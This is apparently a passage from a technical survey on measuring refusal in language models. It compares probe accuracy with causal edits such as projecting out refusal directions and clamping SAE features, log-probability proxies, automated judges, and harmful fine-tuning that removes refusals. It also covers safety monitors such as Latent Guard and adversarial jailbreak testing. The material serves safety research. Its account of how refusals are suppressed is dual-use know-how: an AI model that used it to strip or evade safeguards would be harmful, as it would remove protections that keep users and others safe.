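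They also measured geometric overlap and concluded that it can help find candidates but isn't sufficient for choosing an edit. This agrees with Sharma and colleagues' finding for categories of refusal, although the models and kind of edit differed. The linear example suggests a common reason, which is that a measure of how directions or features are arranged leaves out how strongly later computation depends on them.

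The number of edited features mattered too. The researchers clamped several top-ranked LlavaGuard features, fixing their strengths at chosen values. This suppressed the toxicity signal and preserved the benign one only when they clamped about four to eight features. In Qwen3.5, deleting a small share of the ranked features weakened the signal, but deleting more brought it back. Testing only one size of edit could have given an experimenter the wrong impression of either model. Experimenters also need to test the size they choose on fresh inputs.

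Removing random features had no effect on the signal, but this is a weak control unless those features are active about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones.

The study's most impressive figures also need careful interpretation, because they come from a classifier that reads the SAE features. In LlavaGuard, deleting 5% of the ranked features cut the average probability of implicit toxicity from 87.3% to 0.0%, and inserting 30% of them into benign examples raised it from 9.4% to 83.7%. The edit changes the classifier's own inputs, and it starts with ones that affect its output because the ranking for this test took the classifier into account. A large change in that output is therefore expected. The text that LlavaGuard then generated became only modestly safer.

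## Why separating harmful from benign prompts does not prove control

A probe's output, like that of the classifier in the LlavaGuard experiment, can be a poor guide to the model's behaviour. A probe can reach a high AUC by detecting topic or wording, and even if it detects harmfulness, the model's refusals may not depend on that information.

### What a probe can read instead of harmfulness

Probes usually read the activation at the end of the prompt. If every harmful prompt in a dataset ends with a full stop and no benign prompt does, a probe could reach an AUC of 1 by detecting the full stop. Projecting out the direction it found would remove information about punctuation, and the model would probably still refuse harmful prompts.

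Real datasets have less obvious versions of this problem. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on weighted word counts, without a language model. It separated the harmful requests in AdvBench from the everyday instructions in Alpaca with an AUC of 0.992. A probe AUC of 0.99 on this popular pair of datasets is therefore no evidence that a model represents harmfulness.

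For their own probes, Lee and colleagues took 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts from a single collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, so the two groups would differ less in style. They fitted each probe to the activations of an intact chat model and froze the probe. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, which damaged its refusals, and applied the frozen probe again. They also trained new probes on three base models that had never learned to refuse.

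| Classifier | AUC | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, no language model | 0.834–0.846 | That an AUC of about 0.84 on these prompts requires anything beyond word choice |
| New probes on three base models | 0.907–0.944 | That the separation depends on refusal training |
| Frozen probes on Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning | 0.892–0.997 | That a high AUC means the model still refuses |

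The probes on base models scored at least 0.061 higher than the word-count baseline, so the activations contain information beyond word frequencies. That information could be harmfulness or something else that word counts miss, such as sentence structure. Probes on the chat versions of the same three models scored 0.946 to 0.976, so later training may have improved the separation a little, but most of it was already present in the base models.

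The last row of the table is the most direct evidence against treating a probe as a measure of refusal. After the heaviest fine-tuning, Llama refused none of the AdvBench requests it was tested on, down from 92–96%, but the probe still separated harmful from benign prompts. Refusal may still have depended on the information the probe reads before fine-tuning, since fine-tuning could have left that information in place and broken a later step that turns it into a refusal.

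The top of that range is inflated because the frozen probes were tested on the same prompts used to fit them. This probably explains why they reached 0.997 in a damaged model, while cross-validated probes reached at most 0.973 in the intact one. On new prompts, the frozen probes scored between 0.824 and 0.942, and the word counts scored 0.813. With 200 prompts per group, an AUC of 0.824 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the weakest probe may have been no better than word counts.

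### Readable at one layer, effective at another

Lee and colleagues also tested at which layers intact activations could restore refusal. They ran the intact and damaged versions of Llama side by side and, for every generated token, replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with the intact model's.

A probe on layer 9 of the intact model separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUC of 0.958. But replacing the damaged model's layer 9 activation with the intact model's restored refusal on at most 1% of harmful prompts, while doing the same at layer 15 restored it on 77% to 91%. The layer 9 replacement restored everything a probe could read there, but the layers after it were still damaged, so the information no longer led to a refusal. Whether a signal affects behaviour depends on these later layers, which a probe doesn't measure.

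In Llama, putting the intact model's refusal direction back into the damaged layers recovered little refusal, and less than restoring the whole activation did. In OLMo-2-13B, a one-dimensional summary of the difference between intact and damaged activations could match restoring the whole activation. A single direction may therefore be enough to restore refusal in one model but not in another, even when probes work well in both.

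### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Most probe datasets can't be used to distinguish a representation of harmfulness from one of refusal. If a model refuses all 100 harmful prompts and answers all 100 benign ones, the labels "harmful" and "refused" match on every prompt, so training on either label would produce the same probe.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* avoids this problem by examining harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. The paper calculates the average activation for refused harmful prompts and for answered harmless ones, then checks which average the activations from the model's mistakes resemble more. It does this at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, the formatting that follows the request.

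At the end of the request, the mistaken cases mostly grouped by harmfulness, but at the end of the template they grouped by whether the model refused. The pattern appeared in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, although in Llama 2 the refusal grouping emerged only in later layers. The harmless prompts came from XSTest and contained alarming words. At the end of the request they were still closer on average to the harmless group, so vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain the grouping there.

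Removing only the template's formatting tokens after the request also lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 96% to 58.9%. Two probes trained on the same prompts may therefore measure different things if one is applied at the last word of the request and the other at the end of the template.

The paper then tests whether the two signals have different effects. Because adding either direction can cause refusals, the paper follows each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model is to answer with "Certainly" or "No". In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

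The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, because a direction that only promoted refusing words would not produce "Certainly". The second is harder to interpret because "No" is a refusing word, so the refusal direction could keep the answer the same regardless of the model's judgement of harm. Both tests add a direction, so they don't show whether removing the harmfulness direction would stop refusal.

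### Measuring what pushes the model towards refusal

A probe's AUC can stay the same while a model becomes much more likely to refuse. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He et al., 2026) measures probe AUC and refusal separately. Each transformer layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token's activation by itself. Both add their output to the residual stream.

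To measure how far an activation supports refusal, the researchers apply the model's final output map to it early, as if no layers remained. This gives a logit z for each possible next token. The refusal evidence is

E = log Σ exp(z) over refusing tokens − log Σ exp(z) over complying tokens

A module's refusal writing score is the change in E when the module adds its output. The harm-selective gap is the average writing score on harmful prompts minus the average on benign ones. For example, if a module raises E from −1 to 2 on harmful prompts and from −4 to −3.5 on benign ones, its writing scores are 3 and 0.5, and the gap is 2.5. A module that raised E by 3 on every prompt would have a gap of 0, even though it would push the model towards refusing everything.

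Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models of 1 to 27 billion parameters with their chat versions. The probe AUC, averaged over layers, did not systematically increase after training, but the harm-selective gap of the MLPs, summed over all layers, increased in all 18 pairs. Training also made the MLPs' output more specific to refusal. Their positive effect on refusing words was 1.1 times their effect on sets of unrelated control words in the base models, and 4.2 times in the chat models.

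This AUC result differs slightly from that of Lee and colleagues, who found a gain of 0.026 to 0.043 at every layer they compared. But Weng and colleagues probed the output of each module, while Lee and colleagues probed the whole residual stream. In both studies, harmful and benign prompts were already easy to separate before the model learned to refuse.

The writing score is closer to behaviour than a probe AUC because it uses the model's own output map, but it is still measured on an unedited model. To test whether the modules are linked, the researchers altered earlier attention outputs, which changed the final refusal evidence. Restoring the original outputs of later MLPs undid much more of that change than restoring those of later attention modules. This supports the proposed route from attention to MLPs, but the researchers measured the effect on a score rather than on the text of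 the model's answers.

### How removal can miss the signal that matters

Even a direction that separates harmful from benign prompts well may mostly represent something the model doesn't use to refuse. A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen with a difference of means. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first coordinate of an activation is above 1. The second coordinate represents how formal the prompt is and has no effect on refusal. In the prompts used to find the direction, the harmful ones happen to be more formal, so their activations average (2, 6) while the benign ones average (0, 0).

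The difference of means is (2, 6), or (0.316, 0.949) after rescaling to length 1. Formality, the second coordinate, accounts for 90% of its squared length. Projecting out this direction changes the first coordinate from x to 0.9x − 0.3y, where y is the formality coordinate.

| Prompt | Activation | First coordinate after removal | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, harmful | (2, 6) | 0 | Yes | No |
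| Informal, harmful | (2, 0) | 1.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Formal, benign | (0, 6) | −1.8 | No | No |
| Informal, benign | (0, 0) | 0 | No | No |

The edit stops the model from refusing the formal harmful prompt but barely affects the informal one. Among informal prompts, the gap between harmful and benign falls only from 2 to 1.8. An experimenter who tested only on prompts like the original ones would think the edit had removed the signal for refusal, when it had mostly removed formality.

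The spread within each group determines how well this direction works as a probe. Suppose the first coordinate and formality are independent and normally distributed within each group, with variances of 0.25 and 9. The AUC along the difference of means is then 0.94. Removing the direction makes the two group averages equal, as it always does on the prompts used to calculate the direction. But because formality varies so much, the edit also spreads out the first coordinate. The refusal rate falls from 98% to 16% on harmful prompts and rises from 2% to 16% on benign ones.

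A classifier can correct for the spread by using

w = Σ⁻¹(harmful mean − benign mean)

where Σ is the covariance matrix within each group. This gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot among prompts of the same kind. In the example, w is (8, 0.67), which points almost entirely along the first coordinate. Its AUC is 0.999, and removing it lowers the first coordinate of the informal harmful prompt from 2 to 0.01. If the variance were the same in every direction, the correction would make no difference.

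Even with this correction, the direction may not control refusal. If we swap the two variances, formality hardly varies within a group and the first coordinate varies a lot. The corrected classifier then relies almost entirely on formality and has an AUC very close to 1. Removing its direction leaves the first coordinate of both harmful prompts above 1.9, so the model still refuses them. The covariance shows which differences separate the groups most reliably, but not which of them the model uses.

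### Why a good score can predict the wrong effect

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a more general version of this point. Suppose two coordinates have the same value on every natural prompt, and the model's output equals the second. A probe that reads the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly and implies that raising that coordinate by 1 would raise the output by 1. But changing only the first coordinate has no effect on the output. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the two coordinates never differ on them.

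The same limit applies to correlations, differences between group averages and any other score calculated only from natural activations and outputs. If an edit moves activations in a way that natural prompts never do, such a score can't determine the size of the effect, or even whether the output rises or falls. The gradient can provide this information because the model's own computation determines it. It gives the rate at which the output changes when an activation moves slightly in a chosen direction.

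Guo and colleagues tested how much this matters for SAE features in four language models, using tasks that included naming capitals, completing repeated patterns and arithmetic, but not refusal. The median effect of a small edit, calculated from the gradient, was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the effect implied by a probe. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Deleting the feature with the highest discovery score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

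The researchers also tested whether each method could predict if deleting a feature would raise or lower the output. Among deletions that had some effect, the gradient was right 91% to 97% of the time and the probe 17% to 35%. The probe did worse than a coin toss partly because it read only the last token, so it predicted no change when a feature was active only at earlier tokens, and the researchers counted that as wrong. The gradient was accurate for small edits, but when the researchers pushed features to five times their natural maximum, most of its predictions were off by more than half.

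An experimenter could apply the same check to refusal features, although the study doesn't show that they behave the same way. The check would have to cover benign prompts too, because a feature with a large effect on refusal may have an equally large effect on other answers.

In *CRaFT*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about refusal. Features that are more active on harmful prompts than on benign ones may respond to topics and phrases that harmful prompts share. They therefore look for features on prompts near the refusal boundary, where the model gives substantial probability to both a refusing and a complying first word. They rank prompts by the smaller of the two probabilities, so a prompt with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48 scores 0.48, while one with 0.97 and 0.01 scores 0.01.

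Near the boundary, researchers can trace which features favour refusal and which favour compliance within a single prompt, so topic and wording stay fixed. In Gemma-3-1B, editing the feature with the highest activation left behaviour close to its original level, whether or not the prompts came from near the boundary. Editing features chosen for their influence on the first word had a much larger effect. The comparison used one feature per method in a small model, so it shows that activation rankings can pick a feature with little influence, but it is weak evidence of how often they do. All the boundary prompts were harmful, so choosing features this way doesn't test whether an edit would leave responses to benign prompts unchanged.

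A classifier may detect harmful prompts without providing selective control over refusal. Kwon (2026) reports in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* that a probe with an AUC of 1.0 yielded no steering setting that raised refusals of harmful prompts without also raising refusals of benign ones.

### Where a good probe is still useful

An accurate probe can still be useful despite these results. Guo and colleagues still recommend using discovery scores to find candidate features, provided that any claim about an intervention's effect is supported by evidence about the intervention itself. A monitor that flags harmful requests only has to keep classifying prompts correctly, so it can rely on a signal that doesn't affect the model's behavior.

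*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* builds a monitor like this, called Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations at the end of the request with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. The paper tests Latent Guard and the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 on requests that the chat model handled wrongly. The table shows the share of prompts that each monitor classified correctly.

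| Chat model | Refused harmless: Latent Guard | Refused harmless: Llama Guard 3 | Answered harmful: Latent Guard | Answered harmful: Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100% | 84.4% | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3 | 78.5% | 50.0% | 59.3% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2 | 91.6% | 50.0% | 54.6% | 59.4% |

A monitor that called everything harmless would score 100% on the refused harmless prompts and 0% on the answered harmful ones, so both results matter. Averaged over the two groups, Latent Guard did better for all three chat models. It was still unreliable for Llama 3 and Qwen2, missing more than 40% of the harmful requests that each model had answered.

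A monitor also needs a threshold. If fine-tuning lowers every score equally, harmful prompts may fall below that threshold without any change in the AUC. Lee and colleagues found shifts like this across their six damaged models. With its original threshold, the frozen probe classified at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 tests, compared with 50% for guessing. In Llama, resetting the threshold using only benign prompts raised average accuracy on new prompts from 60% to 71%, with harmful and benign prompts weighted equally.

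Latent Guard's harmfulness scores, by contrast, hardly changed on harmful prompts after fine-tuning on up to 400 examples. This may be partly because it averages its comparison over all layers, while each frozen probe reads only one. Anyone who relies on a monitor after changing the model should therefore retest its threshold as well as its AUC. After projection, a monitor that reads the deleted direction will measure a component of zero on every prompt, so it has to read the activations before the edit or run on an unedited copy of the model.

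Probe scores can also help determine when to intervene, even if editing the model along the probe's direction would work poorly. Weng and colleagues used probe scores and refusal writing scores to choose which reminder, if any, to add to a prompt before the model answered. They tested this on eight models, mostly with prompts the models had previously handled wrongly. The average of three error rates was 61.6% without reminders, 38.1% when only probe scores guided the choice and 30.3% when both kinds of score were used. The probe improved behaviour by guiding the choice of reminder, and the reminder's text then changed the model's answers.

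## How well log-probabilities stand in for refusals

A log-probability proxy is closer to behaviour than a probe because it comes from the model's output, but researchers compute it before the model writes an answer. Arditi and colleagues used one such score to choose their refusal directions, and Sharma and colleagues used another to measure how categories of refusal affect one another. Whether those results hold for real answers depends on how well the scores predict refusals.

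### Three ways to score refusal without an answer

The refusal score of Arditi and colleagues is the log-odds that the answer begins with a token from a set R, which they chose for each family of models:

first-token score = log(P/(1 − P)), where P = Σ p(t) over the tokens t in R

For Llama-3, R contains only the token "I", as in "I cannot". For Qwen, it contains the first tokens of "I'm sorry" and "As an AI".

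Another score is the log-probability of a fixed phrase, such as "I can't". The model gives each token a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it, so the log-probability of the phrase is a sum:

log p(phrase) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

No term can be positive, so a phrase never scores higher than its own beginning, and scores for phrases of different lengths aren't comparable.

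A label margin comes from a different task. The researcher asks the model to classify a request with one of two labels, such as REFUSE and COMPLY, and calculates

margin = log p(REFUSE) − log p(COMPLY)

If each label is a single token, the margin equals the difference between the two labels' logits, because the normalizing constant cancels. Sharma and colleagues used a version of this margin with two fixed responses in place of labels.

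Suppose a model's answer to a prompt begins with "I" with probability 0.70, "Sorry" with 0.05, "Sure" with 0.20 and something else with 0.05. Answers that begin with "I" start "I can't" 50% of the time, "I cannot" 30% and "I'd be happy to" 20%. When asked for a label, the model gives REFUSE a probability of 0.24 and COMPLY 0.06.

| Proxy | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First-token score, with R = {"I", "Sorry"} | log(0.75/0.25) | 1.10 |
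| Log-probability of "I can't" | log(0.70 × 0.50) | −1.05 |
| Label margin | log 0.24 − log 0.06 | 1.39 |

If the model refuses exactly when it begins with "I can't", "I cannot" or "Sorry", it refuses with probability 0.35 + 0.21 + 0.05 = 0.61. The first-token set has a probability of 0.75, which is too high because it also counts replies that begin with "I'd be happy to". The phrase "I can't" has a probability of 0.35, which is too low because it leaves out "I cannot" and "Sorry". The margin can't be converted into a refusal rate, because it would still be 1.39 if the two labels had probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.00005 and the model nearly always wrote something else.

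### Why researchers use them

The main reason to use log-probabilities as a proxy for refusals is that they take less compute than generating full answers. To choose a direction for Llama-3 8B, Arditi and colleagues had to score 10,240 combinations of candidate direction and prompt, each of which took one pass through the model. Full answers, with the 512-token limit the paper uses elsewhere, could have required generating more than 5 million tokens. With the proxy, the whole selection took about an hour even for the largest models.

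The scores are also continuous, so they can detect a change too small to turn a refusal into an answer. They have no sampling noise, because the same prompt always gives the same probabilities, while generated answers can vary. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B each open-ended question ten times and counted the refusals. If a model refuses a question half the time, a rate based on ten answers has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Always picking the most likely token would also remove this noise, but each prompt would then give only a yes or no.

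### The most direct check against generated answers

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) compared a proxy with labelled answers to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the full answers, and a language model and human reviewers labelled them using four types of refusal and five types of compliance. On 100 answers, the human and model labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.934, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Llama refused 62.7% of the harmful prompts and 1.2% of the harmless ones.

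The proxy was the log-probability of "I can't", with the probabilities for the straight and curly apostrophes added. It covered about 88% of the refusals, but its AUC for separating refusals from other answers was only 0.764 on a balanced sample.

Both figures can be right because the 88% is the share of refusals that the chosen wording accounts for, while the AUC compares refused prompts with answered ones. If the model also gave "I can't" a high probability on prompts that it went on to answer, the AUC would be lower but the 88% would not change.

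The 12% of refusals with other wording can't explain the low AUC by themselves. The AUC is an average over refusals, so if the balanced sample has the same mix of wordings,

0.764 = 0.88 × (AUC for covered refusals) + 0.12 × (AUC for the rest)

The AUC for refusals with the expected wording is at most 0.764/0.88, or 0.87. It would be that high only if all the other refusals scored below every answered prompt, giving them an AUC of 0. If the other refusals scored no better than chance, it would be 0.80. A refusal with the expected wording therefore scores below an answered prompt in at least 13% of pairs.

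The averages match much better. On 2,500 harmful prompts, the mean probability of "I can't" was 63.1%, and the model refused 62.7% of harmful prompts in the full set. But if the phrase accounts for only 88% of refusals, an accurate proxy should average about 55%. The figures probably match because two errors cancelled. The proxy missed some refusals and gave the phrase too much probability on prompts that the model answered. An average may therefore estimate the overall refusal rate well and still be a poor guide to which prompts the model refuses.

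### What a cut-off of −28 means

Habibi and colleagues also trained a linear model to predict log p("I can't") from 75 SAE features. In three experiments, the cut-offs on the predicted score that best separated refusals from answers were −25.7, −28.0 and −28.2. A log-probability of −28 corresponds to a probability of less than one in a trillion.

The paper takes these cut-offs as a sign that the refusal phrase has a low probability even on prompts the model refuses. The average of 63.1% contradicts this. If more than 38% of the harmful prompts had a log-probability below −5 (a probability of 0.7%), the average would be below 63.1%. So most harmful prompts must have a log-probability above −5, and −28 can't be typical of the ones the model refuses.

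The cut-offs apply to the linear model's predictions, not to the proxy itself. A linear model trained on log-probabilities is fitted to predict their average, which depends heavily on the lowest values. If the phrase has a probability of 0.9 on three prompts and a log-probability of −40 on a fourth, the average probability is 0.675 but the average log-probability is about −10. On the mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, the best cut-off also classified only 69.6% of test prompts correctly, compared with 68.0% for a rule that always predicts that the language model will answer. Researchers therefore have to fit a cut-off for the exact score they use, and even then it may separate refusals from answers poorly.

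### A large shift without a refusal

A proxy can also change a lot while the model keeps answering. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the same model the original and reworded versions of 658 benign requests. A search for stock refusal phrases found none in its answers to the reworded versions. The table gives average log-probabilities.

| Opening | Original request | Reworded request | Change |
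|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | −11.6 | −1.4 | +10.2 |
| "I can't" | −22.3 | −5.9 | +16.4 |
| "I can't fulfill that request." | −24.5 | −8.4 | +16.1 |

The rewording made the full sentence about ten million times as likely, but its typical probability was still only about 1 in 4,300. The change therefore looks very large on a log scale, even though the probability rose by only about 0.0002.

The rows also show where the change came from. After the rewording, the typical probability of "I" was about 25%. Subtracting the first row from the second gives a log-probability of −4.5 for "can't" after "I", or a probability of about 1%. These figures are rough because they come from averages of logarithms, but they suggest that "I" usually led to something other than "I can't". A first-token score with R = {"I"} would be about −1.1 for such a prompt, not far below the threshold for predicting a refusal.

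This was a demanding test for the proxy because the researchers chose the new wording to make the refusal sentence more likely, and the table includes only requests that didn't produce a detected refusal. The table shows that a shift of this size can happen without a refusal, but not how often that happens with ordinary prompts or after a projection.

An effect AUC on the log scale could therefore penalize an edit for a selective change. A fall in the phrase's log-probability from −8.4 to −24.5 on a benign prompt wouldn't change the answer. A fall from −0.1 to −5 on a harmful prompt is smaller, but it cuts the phrase's probability from 90% to below 1% and probably ends the refusal.

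### Where the proxies fail

Many refusals begin with words that also begin ordinary answers, most clearly "I". How often "I" leads to a refusal probably depends on the prompt, because it may usually be followed by "can't" after a harmful request and by "'d be happy to" after a benign one. The same score can then correspond to different refusal rates for the harmful and benign prompts that a selectivity test compares.

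Models also refuse without any of the usual openings. Under the labels that Habibi and colleagues used, refusals include answers that redirect the user, decline only part of a request or correct it. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, give the example of a question about when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. The response they count as a refusal begins by pointing out that Orwell didn't write it, and its first word, "George", is unlikely to be in a list of refusal tokens.

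A refusal can come later in the answer too. A model may start by summarising the request and then decline it, or apologise and then help. In a reasoning model, the first token usually begins the chain of thought, whatever the model decides afterwards. Researchers could compute the score at the end of the chain instead, but they would have to generate the chain first. They would also need several chains for each prompt, because different chains can lead to different decisions. This would bring back the extra computation and the sampling noise.

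Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, use a score that covers the whole answer. They take an answer written by the steered model and feed it, one token at a time, to the model with and without steering. Wherever the two versions would choose different next tokens, they subtract the logit of the unsteered choice from the logit of the steered one, then average over positions. The score detects effects after the first word, but it measures any difference that steering makes, so a change of style could count as much as a change from refusing to helping. For their main tests of steering, Cheng and colleagues generated answers and measured how many avoided refusal.

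The answer format can also suppress refusals. Epifantsev and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 3,668 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They asked each question with and without its answer options. With the options, they counted a refusal whenever the most likely next token wasn't A, B, C or D. This almost never happened, even on questions that Llama refused most of the time when asked without options. The probability of a refusing first token also stayed near zero. The instruction to reply with a letter was the part of the prompt that suppressed refusals.

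In Llama, the researchers then deleted the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. On questions that the model usually refused in open-ended form, the probability of the refusing token rose from under 1% to about 5%, while deleting random heads had little effect. This supports the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing. However, the result covers only the first token, and the correct letter kept a probability of about 65%. A label margin may have a similar weakness because it also forces the model to choose from a short list. A model can label a request REFUSE and still comply when given the request directly.

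For work on projection, the most serious failure occurs when an edit suppresses the refusal words but not the decision to refuse. Suppose a model begins its response with "I" (as in "I can't") with probability 0.90, "Unfortunately" with 0.06 and "Sure" with 0.04, and an edit lowers the logit of "I" by 6.

| First word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 90% | 2% |
| "Unfortunately" | 6% | 59% |
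| "Sure" | 4% | 39% |

With R = {"I"}, the first-token score falls from 2.2 to −3.8, which would suggest that the edit removed nearly all refusals. But if "Unfortunately" also leads to a refusal, the actual refusal rate falls only from 96% to 61%. This is why Arditi and colleagues excluded directions from the last layers. Generated answers are a more direct check because new ways of refusing would appear in the text.

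### Reading the answers instead

Substring matching takes the least computation of the methods for identifying refusals among a model's generated answers. Arditi and colleagues looked for 12 phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", anywhere in an answer of up to 512 tokens. This finds refusals that come after an opening, which a first-token score misses. But the list doesn't contain "I won't" or "Unfortunately", so it would miss refusals that use only those words. It would also count a book review that says "I cannot recommend this highly enough" as a refusal. A search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe will also miss the same word with a curly one.

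A safety classifier measures whether an answer is harmful, not whether it is a refusal, so Arditi and colleagues report measures of both. The classifier is of little use for benign prompts, because a refusal and a helpful answer are both safe.

A general language model can judge answers using a more detailed definition of refusal. Jain and colleagues used Llama-3.1 70B as the judge and compared its labels with their own for 150 answers. The labels matched for about 91% of them. In 12 of the 13 disagreements, the judge marked a qualified answer as a response when the written rules counted it as a refusal. The judge therefore underestimated the refusal rate in this sample by about 8 percentage points. If an edit turned firm refusals into these qualified answers, the judge would miss more refusals after the edit than before and overestimate the edit's effect.

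Judges also disagree with one another. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* tests a defence that steers models towards refusing, and uses four automated judges from three model families. All four gave the same verdict on 72.8% of the answers. If the verdicts are yes or no, pairs of judges agreed on average on between 82% of answers (if every split was two against two) and 86% (if every split was three against one). The table shows the share of answers from Falcon-Mamba-7B that three of the judges counted as successful attacks.

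| Judge | Without the defence | With the defence | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.0% | 5.0% | 93.0 points |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 96.0% | 1.5% | 94.5 points |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 78.0% | 2.0% | 76.0 points |

The results from all three judges support the claim that the defence has a large effect. But two of the judges were 20 points apart before the intervention and 3 points apart after it, so their disagreement doesn't cancel when researchers subtract one rate from the other. Whether researchers find a side effect of 5 points could easily depend on which judge they chose.

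Two human raters agreed with the paper's main automated judge on 94.8% of answers, with a kappa of 0.90. Agreement among the four judges was lower, but one judge can be accurate while others make more mistakes. The human check is better evidence for the main results than a vote among the judges would be, because judges with similar training may make the same errors.

Incoherent answers are a separate problem. In the same paper, a competing method had an attack success rate of 100% on harmful prompts, although fewer than one in nine of its answers passed a coherence check. The rest were mostly repetitive text, which the judge counted as compliance. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead gave incomplete answers the same score as refusals. The same broken output would therefore count as compliance in one study and as refusal in the other. Labeling broken text separately from compliance and refusal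 avoids both errors.

### Calibrating a proxy before and after an edit

A proxy is calibrated if prompts with a given score have a known refusal rate. To calibrate one, researchers generate and label answers for a sample of prompts, then find how the refusal rate changes with the score. If they only need to predict whether the model will refuse, they can choose a cut-off score, but they should test it on prompts outside the sample.

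Jain and colleagues trained a model to begin every refusal with one special token and every other answer with a different one, then used the probability of the refusal token as their proxy. This probability doesn't depend on whether the model says "I can't" or "Unfortunately". Because it may still not match the true refusal rate, they tried many cut-offs and measured correct and mistaken refusals at each one. They also used a judge to label the generated text, since the refusal token doesn't guarantee that a refusal will follow. The method requires training, so it can't measure refusal in an existing model without changing that model.

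A calibration made before an edit may not hold afterwards. For example, Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 200 examples in which every refusal began with "I can't provide this." This directly trained the model to produce the phrase whose probability they used as a proxy for refusal. The table compares the average probability of "I can't" on 5,000 prompts with a judge's refusal rate on 200 of them, half harmful and half harmless. The figures for harmless prompts are derived from the paper's reported precision and recall.

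| | Proxy before | Judge before | Proxy after | Judge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 63% | 74% | 98% | 97% |
| Harmless prompts | under 1% | 4% | 30% | 38% |
| Overall accuracy | 81% | 85% | 84% | 80% |

On harmful prompts, the proxy was 11 points below the judge before training and 1 point above it afterwards. On harmless prompts, the gap grew from about 3 points to 8. Training made the model slightly more accurate as measured by the proxy, but less accurate as measured by the judge.

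The comparison is an imperfect test of the proxy. With 100 prompts per group, the judge's rates have standard errors of up to 5 points, and the fall in its accuracy measure could be due to chance. The judge also saw only the first 30 tokens of each answer, so it could have counted an apology followed by help as a refusal. This may be one reason it found more refusals before training than the 62.7% in the full answers. Still, an intervention that changes the usual wording of refusals should change a proxy's errors, and projection can change that wording too.

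Researchers therefore need labelled answers from both the original and the edited model. In a hypothetical example with 1,000 harmful prompts, they divide the prompts at a fixed cut-off, label 100 answers from each model and estimate the refusal rate on each side of the cut-off.

| | Prompts above cut-off | Labelled refusals above | Prompts below cut-off | Labelled refusals below | Estimated refusal rate |
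|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 500 | 46 of 50 | 500 | 4 of 50 | 50% |
| After the edit | 100 | 9 of 10 | 900 | 27 of 90 | 36% |

The last column weights each side by its number of prompts. For example, the value after the edit is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36%. The proxy suggests that refusals fell from 50% to 10%, but the labelled answers show a fall of only 14 points, because many refusals after the edit have low scores. Labelling only the high-scoring prompts would have missed those refusals.

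The proxy saves a lot of labeling before the edit but almost none after it. Before the edit, the estimate has a standard error of 2.7 points. A random sample of 100 answers would have a standard error of 5 points, and it would take about 340 labels to reach 2.7. After the edit, the estimate's standard error is 4.5 points, compared with 4.8 for a random sample of 100.

Researchers should repeat the calculation separately for plainly benign and borderline prompts, because a cut-off fitted on harmful prompts may not suit them. They should also hide which version of the model wrote each answer from the people or models that label it. If the proxy remains accurate in every group, researchers can use it to compare many similar edits with little effort. Otherwise, they should base their claims about refusal on the labelled answers.

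## Tests on unrelated tasks and on prompts outside the original data

Researchers often label answers to prompts from the same datasets they used to find the direction, so an edit that does well on those prompts may not do well on other tasks or on harmful requests with different wording. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Navita Goyal and Hal Daumé test for both problems.

### Three tests of specificity

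Goyal and Daumé study edits meant to reduce over-refusal, so a successful edit makes the model answer more borderline prompts. Refusal of harmful prompts is closely related to this target but should stay the same. They call it the control property, a different use of "control" from controls such as random directions. They divide specificity, their word for selectivity, into three parts.

| Test | What should stay the same | Measure |
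|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated skills | Perplexity of answers to Alpaca prompts; accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K |
| Control | Refusal of ordinary harmful prompts | Share of answers to JailbreakBench requests that Llama Guard 2 judges safe |
| Robustness | Refusal of harmful prompts that look different | The same share, with adversarial text placed before each request |

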